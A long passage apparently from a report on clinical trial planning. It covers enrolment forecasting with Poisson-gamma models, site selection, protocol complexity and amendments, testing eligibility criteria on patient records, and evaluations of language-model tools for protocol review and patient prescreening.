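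Now suppose that 11% of the sites never enrol anybody, the share that Tufts found, and that the rest still average 0.5. The combined rate falls to 26.7 a month, and the forecast becomes about 16.5 months. (If the 0.5 already includes the sites that enrol nobody, the planner shouldn't subtract them again.)

To finish in 12 months despite both problems, the sponsor would need 90 sites instead of 60. According to Caudill, ICON proposes 25% more sites than a trial requires, which here would be 75. If all 75 agreed and opened over the same six months, the trial would take just under 14 months.

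These are averages, and a planner also needs to know how far off they might be. If all 60 sites were open from the start and had the same rate, enrolment after 12 months would fall between about 323 and 397 patients in 95% of trials. If their rates varied instead as the gamma curve describes, the range would widen to about 286 to 434, because the planner may happen to pick a slow group of hospitals.

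A plan that only just reaches 360 on average therefore has about an even chance of being late. The sponsor would need about 69 sites for a 90% chance of finishing on time, even if they all opened on the first day. A drug maker that wants a realistic date should ask for the probability of finishing on time, because a date given alone may have only an even chance of being met.

The standard model assumes that each site's enrolment rate stays the same. Turchetta, Savy and colleagues (2023), in *A time-dependent Poisson-Gamma model for recruitment forecasting in multicenter studies*, call that assumption "rarely appropriate" in real studies. Investigators may spend the first few weeks enrolling patients they already know and then wait for new ones, or they may start slowly while staff learn the protocol. Turchetta and colleagues let the rates follow a flexible curve over time, and tried the method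 on simulated trials and a Canadian cohort study. *Patient recruitment forecasting in clinical trials using time-dependent Poisson-gamma model* (2024) adds statistical tests of whether rates have changed.

Site openings need their own forecast. *Enrollment Forecast for Clinical Trials at the Portfolio Planning Phase* (2023) uses past site records to predict when each country will start, then when its sites will open, and then how many patients they will enrol. In the example above, late openings delayed the trial by three months and sites that enrolled nobody delayed it by one and a half, so a perfect forecast of enrolment rates would still miss most of the delay.

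### Updating the forecast and reading an alert

Once patients begin to join, the planner can combine the original estimate with each site's record. The starting curve counts as if the planner had already watched the site for four months and seen two patients. If the site then enrols n patients in t months, the new estimate is (2 + n) ÷ (4 + t) a month. After four months, the results are:

| Patients enrolled in four months | The site's own monthly average | Updated estimate per month |
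|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.25 |

Four months is a short record, so the update pulls every site's forecast towards the average. The forecast for a site with no patients falls from 0.5 to 0.25 a month, not to zero. A site with eight patients has probably had some luck, so its forecast is below two a month.

Under this model, a quarter of all sites would have no patients after four months, even with nothing unusual happening. In a trial with 60 sites, a manager alerted to every such site would get 15 alerts. If the manager closed all 15 sites, the trial would lose the nearly four patients a month it could have expected from them.

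If 11% of sites will never enrol anybody, about 20 of the 60 would have no patients after four months. Six or seven of those would never enrol anyone, and the other 13 would be ordinary sites that had been slow or unlucky. By month eight, just over half of the sites still without patients would be ones that will never enrol any. Waiting until then would make the alert more reliable, but it would delay replacing those sites by four months.

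Total enrolment is a better early signal. With all 60 sites open, it should be about 120 after four months, and between roughly 90 and 150 in 95% of trials. A total of 75 would mean something is wrong with the plan, even though no single site's record could prove it. A useful version of Orbis predictive intelligence would probably track totals by country and opening date, and use individual sites' records to identify where to investigate first.

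The manager then has to find out why enrolment is slow. The CRA may find the reason sooner by visiting or calling the site than by waiting for another month of enrolment figures. ICON wants its monitoring agent, Meridian, to help prepare these visits and calls. Retraining helps if staff are misreading the entry criteria or forgetting to mention the trial to suitable patients, but not if the hospital has no such patients. Closing a site saves the cost of monitoring it and frees its share of the drug, but doesn't raise enrolment unless another site replaces it.

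Adding sites speeds up enrolment, but only after each one has gone through start-up. If the extra sites open in month seven, the trial that was going to finish in 16.5 months needs 12 of them to get back to 15 months. If they open in month ten, it needs 18. A reliable warning three months earlier would therefore save the sponsor six site contracts, a smaller benefit than "real-time detection" suggests but still worth having.

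### What a language model adds

None of the calculations above needs a language model, and a planner shouldn't ask Claude to guess an enrolment rate when a formula and good records can supply one. Claude's advantage is that it can read text the formulas can't use.

An investigator filling in a questionnaire might report 40 suitable patients a year, then mention three questions later that most of them go to a private clinic for treatment. A database keeps the figure of 40 without that qualification, but a language model can detect that the two answers conflict and draft a question to the investigator. It could also have checked IQVIA's faulty survey against a list of approved drugs before the survey went out.

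Public registries are another source, as they list competing trials. The entry criteria are in free text, so a search by disease will return many trials that recruit different patients. A model can compare the criteria. If a model finds an event in CRAs' notes that will slow a site down, such as a nurse's departure, the planner or a tested rule still has to convert that event into a number for the forecast.

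Claude could also explain a forecast to people who don't want to read about gamma curves. If the finish date moves from month 15 to month 16.5, an agent can rerun the calculation with each assumption changed in turn and report that sites without patients account for the whole difference. That is safer than asking a model why enrolment is slow and accepting its answer. The model could find a plausible reason in the notes, such as a holiday or a slow contract, for each of the 15 sites that had no patients simply by chance.

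### How well the models predict

The newest test shows how easily a model's score can mislead. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four language models, including Claude Opus 5.5, to forecast whether each of 675 phase 3 cancer trials had finished or stopped early. The measure was the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen completed trial a higher score than a randomly chosen stopped one. Claude's AUC was 0.923, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

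Part of that success came from a flaw in the data. When a trial stops, the US registry replaces its planned enrolment with the number of patients who actually joined. An entry of "96 patients" for a large cancer trial therefore reveals the result to a model. Fezzi recovered the original plans from the registry's version histories and found that actual enrolment divided by planned enrolment scored 0.755 without any AI, while planned enrolment alone did no better than guessing.

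The models had also learned about many of the trials in training. With the title, registry number and enrolment removed, they could still give the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials. Fezzi therefore tested them on 136 newer trials whose status had become final since December 2025, again withholding enrolment. Claude's score fell to 0.722, which was still the highest of the four. The lowest was 0.57.

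Claude's training data ran to June 2026, so it could have included the outcomes of some of these trials too. But Claude's lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was widest on the 43 trials that ended after both models' training, which suggests it had some real skill. The evidence is thin, though, because only nine of those trials stopped early.

Fezzi also looked at trials that stopped for reasons other than enrolment. Slow enrolment was the stated reason for 28% of the 434 stopped trials in the full dataset, and others stopped for safety, funding or lack of effect. A model that is good at identifying trials likely to stop could still be poor at predicting how long a healthy trial will take to enrol its patients. The models' probabilities also need checking separately from their ranking of trials. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave a probability of either 0 or 100% for 85% of trials, and did worse overall than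 giving every trial the same probability. ICON could avoid many of these problems by testing its tools on recent trials, using only the records that planners had at the time, but it has not said whether it does this.

*ClinicalReTrial* (2026) addresses enrolment more directly, reporting a model that predicts poor enrolment from a trial's design with a PR-AUC above 0.75. PR-AUC is higher when a model finds more of the true cases with fewer false alarms. The paper's models for enrolment, safety and efficacy identified between 69.5% and 74% of failures at the chosen thresholds.

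An older system, *TrialEnroll* (Yue and Chen, 2024), scored 0.70 on the same measure by using a language model to process the entry criteria and combining the result with ordinary trial data. It also shows which sentences in the criteria affected the prediction most, which may be more useful to a planner than the score. Both systems' results are hard to judge without knowing what share of trials fall in the category being predicted, because random guessing would score that share on this measure. A score of 0.70 is excellent if the share is 10%, but no better than guessing if it is 70%.

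Do, Masquelier and colleagues at Pfizer (2025) combined the two approaches in *Deep Learning-based Prediction of Clinical Trial Enrollment with Uncertainty Estimates*. A small language model trained on clinical text converts a trial's title, aims and entry criteria into numbers. A neural network combines these with facts such as the phase, the countries and the planned numbers of patients and sites to predict a range for total enrolment. The researchers then used the Poisson–gamma model to forecast how long enrolment would take, based on predicted site enrolment rates and start-up times.

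Their system was more accurate than Llama 2, a general language model from 2023 that they had trained further for the same task. The result supports using a language model to read the documents and a statistical model to make the forecast. It doesn't show that Claude would be less accurate than their system, because Llama 2 is far weaker than today's Claude.

Research on individual sites, which OneSearch ranks, is older. In *A Machine Learning Approach for Recruitment Prediction in Clinical Trial Design*, Liu, Allen and colleagues (2021) used data from thousands of past trials to predict each site's monthly enrolment, with smaller errors than the industry's usual methods produced. All of these studies analysed past trials that other people had planned. To show that better rankings fill trials sooner, researchers would have to plan some trials with the new tool and similar trials without it,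 ideally assigning them at random.

### Where site selection goes wrong

Old records can outweigh new ones. Suppose a hospital enrolled 24 patients in 24 months under an investigator who has since left. If the planner adds that record to the starting curve, the hospital's estimated rate is 0.93 patients a month. If the hospital then enrols nobody in the first four months of the new trial, the estimate falls only to 0.81. Without the old record, it would have fallen to 0.25. Giving old results less weight helps, but a note that the investigator has moved helps more, provided a person or model reads it.

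Sites also promise too many patients, partly because they miscount the ones they have and partly because investigators know that a low estimate can lose them the trial. Choosing the sites with the highest estimates makes the problem worse. If every hospital on a list could enrol six patients a year but their guesses ranged from three to twelve, a planner who picked the highest guesses would get the most optimistic investigators and still only six patients a year from each.

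The remedy is to compare each site's earlier promises with its results. A hospital that promised 20 patients last time and enrolled eight delivered 40%, so its new promise of ten should be counted as about four. A CRO can do this only if it has kept the old estimates, and many of them may be in emails and scanned questionnaires. Finding them would be a good, if routine, use for Claude.

Rankings can also concentrate trials in the same hospitals. A hospital that has run many trials has a record, so it ranks well and wins more, while a hospital without a record has little chance to build one. The busy hospital may eventually have too many competing trials to enrol well in any of them. In AllMind's transcript of the July call, Balfe said that many sites, "particularly major academic institutions", were saturated with requests to run trials.

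Part of this is an avoidable error in the ranking, which comes from treating a hospital without a record as a bad one. In the Poisson–gamma example, the estimate for a hospital without a record is the average of 0.5 patients a month, while the estimate for one that enrolled four patients in 12 months is 0.375. The hospital without a record should rank higher, though with less certainty, but a ranking based on total past enrolment would put it last. ICON has not disclosed how OneSearch treats such hospitals.

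The patients at the favoured hospitals may also differ from those who will eventually take the drug. *Clinical trial site matching with improved diversity using fair policy learning* (2022) notes that treatments can work differently across racial, ethnic and income groups, and ranks investigators on the diversity of their patients as well as on expected enrolment. According to *FRAMM* (2023), earlier machine-learning work on predicting sites' enrolment was not designed to improve diversity. FRAMM's method can rank sites with incomplete records without first estimating the missing data. That should help smaller hospitals, which are likely to have the most gaps.

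A sponsor may have to accept slightly slower enrolment to get a broader group of patients, and software can only show how much slower it would be. More sites would make the choice easier, and ICON's agreement with Advarra includes work to equip more of them to run trials. But the new sites will get patients only if planners are willing to choose hospitals that have never run a trial for ICON.

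## Writing the protocol and avoiding amendments

A trial's protocol determines which patients hospitals can enrol, and every test it requires takes up time at a visit. Protocol optimisation, another of the four capabilities ICON plans to build with Claude, is meant to improve the protocol before the trial starts.

### Why protocols grow

A late-stage protocol takes several months to write, sometimes half a year. *Insights Informing Strategies for Optimizing the Collection of Clinical Trial Data* (Getz, Botto and colleagues, 2025) describes dozens of team meetings, an average of seven internal reviews, and input from about four outside parties such as scientific advisers and patient groups. Many of the people involved have a reason to add something to the protocol, and few gain anything by removing something. The safety team may want another blood test, the staff who will negotiate the drug's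 price may want a quality-of-life questionnaire, and the scientists may want data for later research.

The average phase III protocol now has 19 endpoints (the outcomes a trial sets out to measure), 30% more than 15 years ago. The data collected per phase III trial grew from about 930,000 items in 2012 to 5.9 million in the latest count.

For that count, 14 drug companies sorted the procedures in 105 of their own protocols by the endpoint each one served. In phase III, 16% of procedures were "non-core", meaning they served only exploratory or minor aims, down from 23% in 2020. The companies also counted repeats beyond the number an endpoint needed, which together with the non-core procedures made up nearly a third of all procedures. The companies may have been lenient with themselves, since in an earlier case study FDA reviewers classed 26% of procedures as non-core, compared with 18% in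 the original classification. Not all of this is waste, because the most common reason for a non-core procedure in phase III was to gather more safety data.

Entry criteria have also grown longer. *Two Decades of Rising Protocol Complexity* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), an analysis of 190,265 registered trials, found that the criteria in a typical industry phase III trial grew from about 21 lines of text in 2004 to 25 in 2025. Writers often start from an earlier protocol for the same disease, so an exclusion that made sense for an older drug can remain for years. The article recommends that every exclusion have a current justification and be reviewed regularly.

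Strict criteria also make a drug's effect easier to detect, because the patients resemble one another more closely. In industry phase III trials, the number of criteria had almost no correlation with whether a trial stopped early. Shortening the list is therefore a poor goal in itself, and a planner has to judge each criterion separately.

### How an amendment travels

*Common Clinical Trial Amendments, why they are submitted* defines a substantial amendment as one likely to have a significant impact on participants' safety or on the trial's scientific value. Suppose a sponsor wants to add a scan to a trial at 120 hospitals in 14 countries, the average size of the phase III trials in Tufts's data. The sponsor's committees approve the change, and then regulators and ethics committees review it. The CRO revises the consent form, the database and the training. It also sends each hospital a new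 budget that covers the scan, which the hospital's lawyers and finance staff negotiate. Patients already in the trial may have to sign a new consent form.

Implementing a protocol amendment takes an average of 260 days from the sponsor's internal approval to the last ethics approval, according to *Shining a Light on the Inefficiencies in Amendment Implementation* (Getz, 2023). For 215 of those days, some hospitals follow the new protocol while others follow the old one. Most hospitals keep enrolling under the old version while they wait, although Getz notes that some postpone or suspend enrolment. Fewer than 2% of amendments paused recruitment or halted the trial, so the 260 days is not the length of the delay to the trial.

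*Navigating Protocol Amendments* (Cole and Thurmond, 2026) reports on a workshop where 122 people from hospitals and sponsors raised budgets and contracts more often than any other problem. Hospitals often get the new protocol without a new budget template, or find that its main text contradicts the table of visits. Some then refuse to process the amendment until every document has arrived. WCG, which ran the workshop and employs Cole, sells services in this area, but the complaints are specific enough to be useful.

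According to the same account, amendments made before a hospital opens to a trial often add more than 90 days to its start-up. About a quarter of substantial amendments come before the first patient's first visit. People in the industry partly blame these early amendments on haste in finishing the protocol. ICON's promise of a faster start-up is most plausible at this stage, because rereading the protocol carefully takes far less time than another round of contracts.

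### How many amendments sponsors could avoid

The latest Tufts figures come from 16 drug companies and CROs, which supplied data on 950 protocols and 2,188 amendments. Getz, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *New Benchmarks on Protocol Amendment Practices, Trends and their Impact*, found that 76% of protocols had at least one amendment, up from 57% in the 2015 study. The mean number rose from 2.1 to 3.3 per protocol. (The 3.3 probably covers only protocols that had amendments, since 2,188 divided by 950 is 2.3.)

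The companies judged 77% of these amendments unavoidable and 23% avoidable. In the previous round, 23% were completely avoidable and another 22% somewhat avoidable, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Acknowledging Cycle Time Impact from Protocol Amendments* (2016). Multiplying these shares by the average number of amendments per protocol gives about 0.9 avoidable amendments then and 0.8 now. Unavoidable ones rose from about 1.2 to 2.5, so by the companies' own classification, all of the growth has been in amendments that better drafting would not prevent.

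That classification looks generous to the companies. Their most common reasons for amending were requests from regulators and changes in the trial's strategy. The companies could have avoided some of those requests by consulting regulators earlier, and a change of strategy is often the company's own choice.

*The Impact of Protocol Amendments on Clinical Trial Performance and Cost* (2016) gives a median direct cost of $141,000 for a phase II amendment and $535,000 for a phase III amendment. These estimates are old and, according to Pharmaceutical Outsourcing's *Diagnosing Protocol Amendment Experience to Drive Clinical Trial Performance*, are based on only 52 protocols. Cole and Thurmond now put the cost in phase III at up to $1 million. At the 2016 median, a sponsor that eliminated every avoidable amendment would save roughly $400,000 per phase III trial, a small part of a large trial's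 budget.

The effect on time is harder to measure. In the 2016 analysis, trials with a substantial amendment took three more unplanned months than those without one. In the newer data, their enrolment and follow-up lasted nearly three times as long. But these trials were also bigger, with nearly 25% more endpoints and 16% more entry criteria, and longer trials have more time to need an amendment. Much of the gap would probably remain without the amendments.

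In a British review, *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials*, Mott, Fitzmaurice and colleagues (2026) examined 100 publicly funded trials and found 846 changes to methods in 90 of them. About 41% were clarifications, such as specifying how long a patient must have been off antidepressants before joining. Entry criteria changed most often. Of the changes with known dates, 45% came in the first year after ethics approval.

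This suggests a tool that checks drafts could help, because unclear wording is already in the draft before any patient joins the trial. However, one amendment can contain many changes, so catching a vague sentence early won't prevent an amendment that the sponsor needs anyway for a new dose.

### What "protocol optimisation" can involve

ICON also listed "protocol digitisation" in its June announcement with Microsoft. The company has not explained how the digitisation or the scenario modelling will work, but published research gives a fair idea of the steps.

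Digitisation means turning a long document into structured data. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a system that splits the protocol into passages and stores them in a searchable database. For each item, the system retrieves the relevant passages, and a language model extracts the answer with a reference that a person can check. Once "creatinine clearance of at least 60" is stored as a test (creatinine clearance), a direction (at least) and a number (60), software can look for contradictions elsewhere in the protocol or try a different number.

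Next, a planner compares the draft criteria with past trials to see which exclusions are unusual. ConcertAI's *A multi-agent AI system integrating real-world data and competitive intelligence* describes three agents that review draft criteria. The first compares them with similar registered trials, the second compares them with how doctors treat such patients in practice, and the third checks for newly approved drugs that could make them out of date. ConcertAI tested its system on 30 cancer cases.

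Planners can then estimate the burden. Getz, Botto and colleagues used scores from 0 to 100 that patients and site staff had given to about 60 common procedures. They multiplied each score by the number of times the procedure was done and added up the results, reducing the patient's score by 10% for anything done at home. If a questionnaire scores 20 and a scan 50, dropping four questionnaires removes 80 points, more than dropping one scan. *A Method to Redesign and Simplify Schedules of Assessment* applies a tool from Faro Health to Merck's protocols and estimates cost, patients' time and complexity for staff.

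Finally, the model can draft a few alternative protocols with these estimates attached, for the sponsor's doctors and statisticians to choose from. The hardest thing to estimate is how each entry criterion affects the number of eligible patients and the trial's result.

### Testing criteria on patient records

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2021) introduced Trial Pathfinder, the software that began this line of work, in *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*. They used the records of 61,094 people with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer to imitate completed trials. For each trial, they selected patients who had received the treatments it compared, kept those who met its entry criteria and compared their survival. They then repeated this with different combinations of criteria.

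They measured survival differences with the hazard ratio. A ratio of 0.8 means that, at any given time, patients on the new drug are dying at 80% of the rate of those on the comparison treatment. To find how much each criterion contributed, they used Shapley values, which average a criterion's effect over every order in which the criteria could be added.

Suppose the ratio is 0.80 with no criteria, 0.78 with an age limit alone, 0.80 with a blood-test limit alone and 0.76 with both. The age limit lowers the ratio by 0.02 if it is added first and by 0.04 if it is added second, so it lowers the ratio by 0.03 on average. The same calculation gives 0.01 for the blood-test limit. A planner who tried the blood-test limit only on its own would conclude that it had no effect.

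Only about 30% of the patients who had received the treatments met the original trials' criteria, according to *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design*. Many common criteria, including several based on laboratory tests, barely changed the hazard ratio. Relaxing the criteria according to the data more than doubled the eligible pool, and the ratio fell by 0.05 on average, so the drugs looked slightly better in the wider group. (*The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* explains the method well but reports the change as a rise.)

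The records are seriously limited, though, because doctors chose who got each drug. A doctor who gave one to a patient with weak kidneys probably had some reason to think the patient would cope, and may have watched the patient more closely. Patients whom doctors thought too frail never got the drug. Dropping a criterion can look safe in the records because doctors were already applying it informally.

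The method is also weaker for a new drug, which is what most of ICON's clients are testing, because no hospital has records of patients who took it outside a trial. Software can still count how many people a criterion excludes, but hospital records can't show whether the drug would hurt them.

Counting the patients that eligibility criteria exclude is still useful. In *Broadening eligibility criteria and diversity among patients*, only 48% of cancer patients with complete data met common strict cutoffs. The odds of exclusion were about three times as high for people aged 75 and over as for those under 50, and Latino and Black patients were also more likely to be excluded.

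### What a looser kidney threshold can cost

Suppose a team is planning a trial of a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys. The draft protocol requires a creatinine clearance (a measure of kidney function) of at least 60 millilitres a minute, and the team is considering lowering the threshold to 45. The chosen hospitals see 600 patients a year who meet the draft criteria, and another 150 who meet all the other criteria but have a clearance between 45 and 60. If 30% of eligible patients join, the change raises enrolment from 180 to 225 patients a year.

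The trial needs 360 patients, half of them on the drug. The response rate is 40% on the comparison treatment and 55% on the drug, a benefit of 15 percentage points. Patients with weaker kidneys may benefit just as much, or they may need lower doses and gain only 5 points.

| | Threshold of 60 | Threshold of 45, same benefit | Threshold of 45, smaller benefit for added patients |
|---|---|---|---|
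| Eligible patients a year | 600 | 750 | 750 |
| Months to enrol 360 | 24 | 19 | 19 |
| Average benefit, in percentage points | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| Chance of detecting the benefit | 82% | 82% | 70% |
| Patients needed for an 82% chance | 360 | 360 | About 480 |
| Months to enrol that many | 24 | 19 | About 26 |

If the added patients benefit as much as the others, the sponsor saves nearly five months. If they gain only 5 points, the trial needs so many more people that it takes longer than it would have without them, despite faster enrolment. At a gain of about 7 points, adding them makes no difference to the trial's length.

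Safety needs a separate calculation. Suppose the drug causes a serious side effect in 5% of patients with good kidney function and 15% of those with poorer kidney function. Among the 180 people on the drug, expected cases would rise from nine to about 13, with about five among the 36 added patients. That is too few to estimate their risk precisely, because five cases in 36 patients is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 30%.

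The team could lower the starting dose for these patients, test their blood more often, or keep the stricter threshold and study these patients later. A model can prepare the table and draft each option, but someone with medical responsibility has to decide whether five months are worth the extra cases. Excluding these patients also has a drawback if doctors will prescribe the drug to them after approval.

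If the sponsor loosens the threshold halfway through the trial, the first 180 patients will differ from the last 180. *Adaptive design methods in clinical trials* calls this a "moving" target population, and it makes the result harder to apply to any particular group. SPIRIT, a guideline on what protocols should contain, also warns of bias if researchers base such changes on the trial's own data. The team can avoid both problems by running a simulation early and acting on it before the trial opens.

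### Language models as writers and reviewers

Early tests of language models that write entry criteria measured how closely the output matched criteria that real trials had used. *AutoTrial* (2023) introduced one such model and reported an F1 score (which combines missed items and false ones) of 0.91 for clinical accuracy on this kind of test. A model would score better on such a test by copying an outdated exclusion than by leaving it out.

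*Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* describes a later, more demanding test, in which Markey and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 write sections of protocols. It scored above 80% for relevance and medical terminology but 40% or less for clinical logic and for references. When the researchers let it retrieve regulators' guidance and registry entries, the two low scores rose to about 80%. A protocol can therefore read like an expert's work even when its reasoning is poor and its sources are missing or invented. Even with retrieval, a person still has to open each cited trial and check that it supports the claim.

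These models may be better suited to reviewing protocols. In *Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments*, Shin, Bhat and Ramanathan (2025) gave GPT-4o the protocols and statistical plans of 15 real trials, with a median length of 178 pages. It extracted basic facts such as the disease, sample size and main endpoint with 95% accuracy. But it placed an American trial in Japan, apparently because the participants were of Japanese descent, and failed to find a planned sample size of 34,000.

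The evidence is weaker for the harder task, judging the statistical plans, because ChatGPT and another model, Grok, graded the answers, and two models can make the same mistake. *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Evaluating Regulatory Compliance of Drug Information* also uses a language model as judge for at least one of its measures. All of these tests used models much older than the Claude that ICON is now deploying, so their scores probably understate what it can do.

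Anthropic released its own protocol-writing tool in January 2026, alongside *Advancing Claude in healthcare and the life sciences*. The tool is a "skill", a package of instructions and scripts for Claude to follow. According to Anthropic's *Clinical Trial Protocol Skill*, Claude first collects details of the drug or device, then searches the US registry for similar trials and the FDA's sites for guidance. It calculates the sample size with a script and drafts the protocol in 12 sections. Anthropic calls the draft preliminary and requires reviews by a statistician, an ethics board and site investigators, among others, before a trial goes ahead.

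Scripps AI Enablement's *Draft a Phase 2/3 clinical-trial protocol from an indication brief* estimates that a full draft takes 5 to 15 minutes with its protocol-drafting skill, compared with two to eight weeks for a person's first draft. Even if that is right, a protocol still needs months of reviews and meetings. Scripps knew of no independent benchmark of the skill. Anthropic publishes scores on a test called Protocol QA, but that test covers laboratory procedures. ICON has not said whether its own tool will build on the skill.

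To save memory, the skill keeps only the 5 to 10 best matches from its searches. If those trials copied an exclusion criterion from one another, Claude may take their agreement as good evidence for keeping it. The remedy is to ask for the medical reason behind each criterion and flag any whose only support is that other trials used it.

Scripps also lists over-optimistic assumptions about the placebo response as a common failure. Its example is a bowel disease trial in which the sponsor expects about 10% of patients on placebo and 35% on the drug to go into remission. With equal groups, about 40 patients in each would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If 20% of the placebo group actually go into remission, each group needs about 135. The script would do the arithmetic correctly in both cases, and the sponsor would discover the wrong assumption only after the trial had begun.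 It would then have to choose between amending the protocol and continuing with a trial too small to give an answer.

### Amendments that follow safety findings

Suppose that six months into a trial three patients develop liver damage, and the sponsor adds a monthly blood test and excludes people with hepatitis. Careful drafting could not have prevented this amendment, which makes patients safer. Of the 204 changes in Mott and colleagues' review that came with a reason, five were due to new safety data, 14 corrected errors, and 15 responded to poor recruitment. The share due to new safety data may well be higher in drug company trials of newer medicines.

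Amendments that companies call unavoidable could still be made faster. Sponsors can generally act on an immediate danger first and seek approval afterwards, but the full change has to reach every hospital. Getz found an average of 89 days between internal approval and the first patient's new consent. The hospitals in Cole and Thurmond's workshops wanted each amendment to come in a standard package with a clean protocol, a marked-up copy, a budget template and named contacts. Claude could help assemble that package and check that a new blood test, for example, appears in the visit table, the consent form and the budget as well as the main text.

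A target for fewer amendments could also harm patients if it counted both safety changes and corrected mistakes. Cole and Thurmond recommend bundling amendments where possible, which saves hospitals work when the changes are clarifications. A safety change, such as a liver warning, should go out without waiting for the next bundle.

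## Finding and screening patients

The four capabilities that ICON announced in July don't include searching for eligible patients, the work that affects enrolment most directly. A CRO is badly placed to do this work because hospitals hold the records, privacy law limits what they can show an outside company about people who haven't joined a trial, and hospital staff are the ones who approach patients.

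### What ICON can reach

ICON comes closest to patient records through Accellacare, its own network of trial sites. According to ICON, one site added to the network, at the medical group Duly Health and Care in Illinois, has 14 medical oncologists and three radiation oncologists. ICON could test Claude at sites like this with staff who already have permission to read the records. But the average phase III trial needs about 120 hospitals, and most of them will be outside the network.

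The March 2026 agreement with Advarra covers many more hospitals but gives ICON less access to each. It connects ICON's technology to the software that sites use to run trials, which Advarra supplies to more than 50,000 investigators. ICON will send training materials and documents straight into that software and see enrolment as it happens. The software mostly holds trial paperwork and records of visits by people already enrolled. ICON should learn sooner when a hospital has enrolled nobody, and hospital staff may have more time to look for patients, but the software can't show which patients with upcoming appointments would qualify for a trial.

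### How prescreening works

Software can search for trials that fit one patient, which suits a doctor, or for patients who fit one trial, which suits a sponsor with 360 places to fill. The steps are much the same either way.

Staff or a model first splits the entry criteria into questions with one answer each. "Adults with heart failure who can tolerate a beta-blocker" becomes three questions, about age, diagnosis and past reactions to beta-blockers. An ordinary database query can usually answer the first two, but somebody may need to read the notes to answer the third. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Evidence Localization in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Chen and Lyu (2026) found that language models helped most with criteria that require reasoning across long documents, and only slightly with criteria such as laboratory tests. A hospital can therefore save money by using a query for test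 results.

The software then searches the patient's records for notes relevant to each question. In *AI-assisted workflow enables rapid, high-fidelity breast cancer clinical trial eligibility prescreening* (Rosenthal, Hahesy and colleagues, 2025), 731 breast cancer patients had 88,518 documents, about 120 each. Tempus, which sells trial matching, describes its method in *Impact of Large Language Models on Trial-to-Patient Matching Efficiency*. For each question, its system retrieves 16 passages of roughly 1,000 characters and gives them to the model. If the only mention of a bad reaction is outside those passages, the model answers without it.

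Next, the model answers each question and points to its evidence. *Matching Patients to Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes TrialGPT, a system from the US National Institutes of Health that labels each inclusion criterion as met, not met, not applicable or lacking enough information. The last label matters because a record that doesn't mention a stroke may belong to someone who never had one, or to someone whose stroke was treated at another hospital.

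The rule that combines the answers should exclude a patient with any clear exclusion and have someone look for a missing test result. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* describes software that emails the investigator for the missing fact and uses the reply to reclassify the patient. So far, its developers have tried it on invented cases.

Study staff check the patients who remain, and the hospital contacts those who pass to explain the trial and ask for their consent.

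ICON could do the first of these steps without seeing any patient records. *Translating evidence into practice* (Syed, Hamidi and colleagues, 2026) estimated that setting up its version of TrialGPT took about four hours of human work. If 120 hospitals each did that for the same trial, they would spend about 480 hours on nearly identical work. A CRO could write and test the questions once and send them out with the protocol. ICON hasn't announced any such plan, but the protocol digitisation it promised in June would supply the source material for the questions.

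### Missed patients and false alarms

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 people with the right disease, 50 of whom are eligible for the trial. Sensitivity is the share of the 50 that the software finds. Specificity is the share of the other 950 that it correctly rejects. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who turn out to be eligible, and it is the measure the staff checking the list will notice. Plain accuracy is a poor guide here, because software that rejected everybody would be 95% accurate.

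Many systems give each patient a score, and the hospital sets the minimum score at which staff check the chart. The table shows three possible minimums, assuming that staff need 20 minutes to check each flagged chart, the time that both Syed's and Rosenthal's teams give for a manual review.

| Setting | Eligible patients found | Eligible patients missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Hours of checking |
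|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (sensitivity 60%, specificity 98%) | 30 | 20 | 19 | 61% | 16 |
| Middle (sensitivity 80%, specificity 96%) | 40 | 10 | 38 | 51% | 26 |
| Broad (sensitivity 96%, specificity 80%) | 48 | 2 | 190 | 20% | 79 |

Reading all 1,000 charts by hand would take 333 hours. Moving from the middle setting to the broad one finds eight more patients but takes 53 more hours, or nearly seven hours per extra patient. A drug maker would consider that a small expense, but a study nurse with one free afternoon a week couldn't do the extra work.

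In the study by Rosenthal and colleagues, checking took staff 43 seconds instead of 20 minutes when the model had already filled in the screening form with its explanations. At that pace, checking the broad list takes less than three hours, so the hospital has little reason to choose a stricter one.

Positive predictive value also falls as eligible patients become rarer. If only five of the 1,000 were eligible, the middle setting would flag four of them and 40 ineligible patients, and the value would drop from 51% to 9%. A score from a study in which a third of the patients were eligible is therefore a poor guide to performance in a trial for a rare disease.

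Syed and colleagues tested their system on 149 patients of a specialist in San Antonio, 11 of whom were eligible for a trial involving psychosis in Alzheimer's disease. The system found nine of the 11, with three false alarms, while the study coordinator found four. Two of the false alarms had a different dementia, Lewy body disease, and the third had a recent heart problem that the protocol excluded for safety. With only 11 eligible patients, the system's true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 52% to 95%. The system used Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, running on the institution's own computers so that no records left the building.

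### The heart failure trial

The best evidence that such software can raise enrolment comes from a randomised trial at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, which Ozan Unlu and colleagues published in JAMA in February 2025. They tested RECTIFIER, a tool that retrieves passages from a patient's notes and has a language model judge them against the entry criteria. According to the hospital group's registry entry, *Manual Versus AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Screening Using Large-Language Models (MAPS-LLM)*, a database query first picked out people with diagnosed heart failure, a recent measurement of how well the heart pumps and a recent visit. The researchers then randomly assigned these people to two groups. In one, staff read the charts, and in the other, RECTIFIER read them and staff made a shorter final check.

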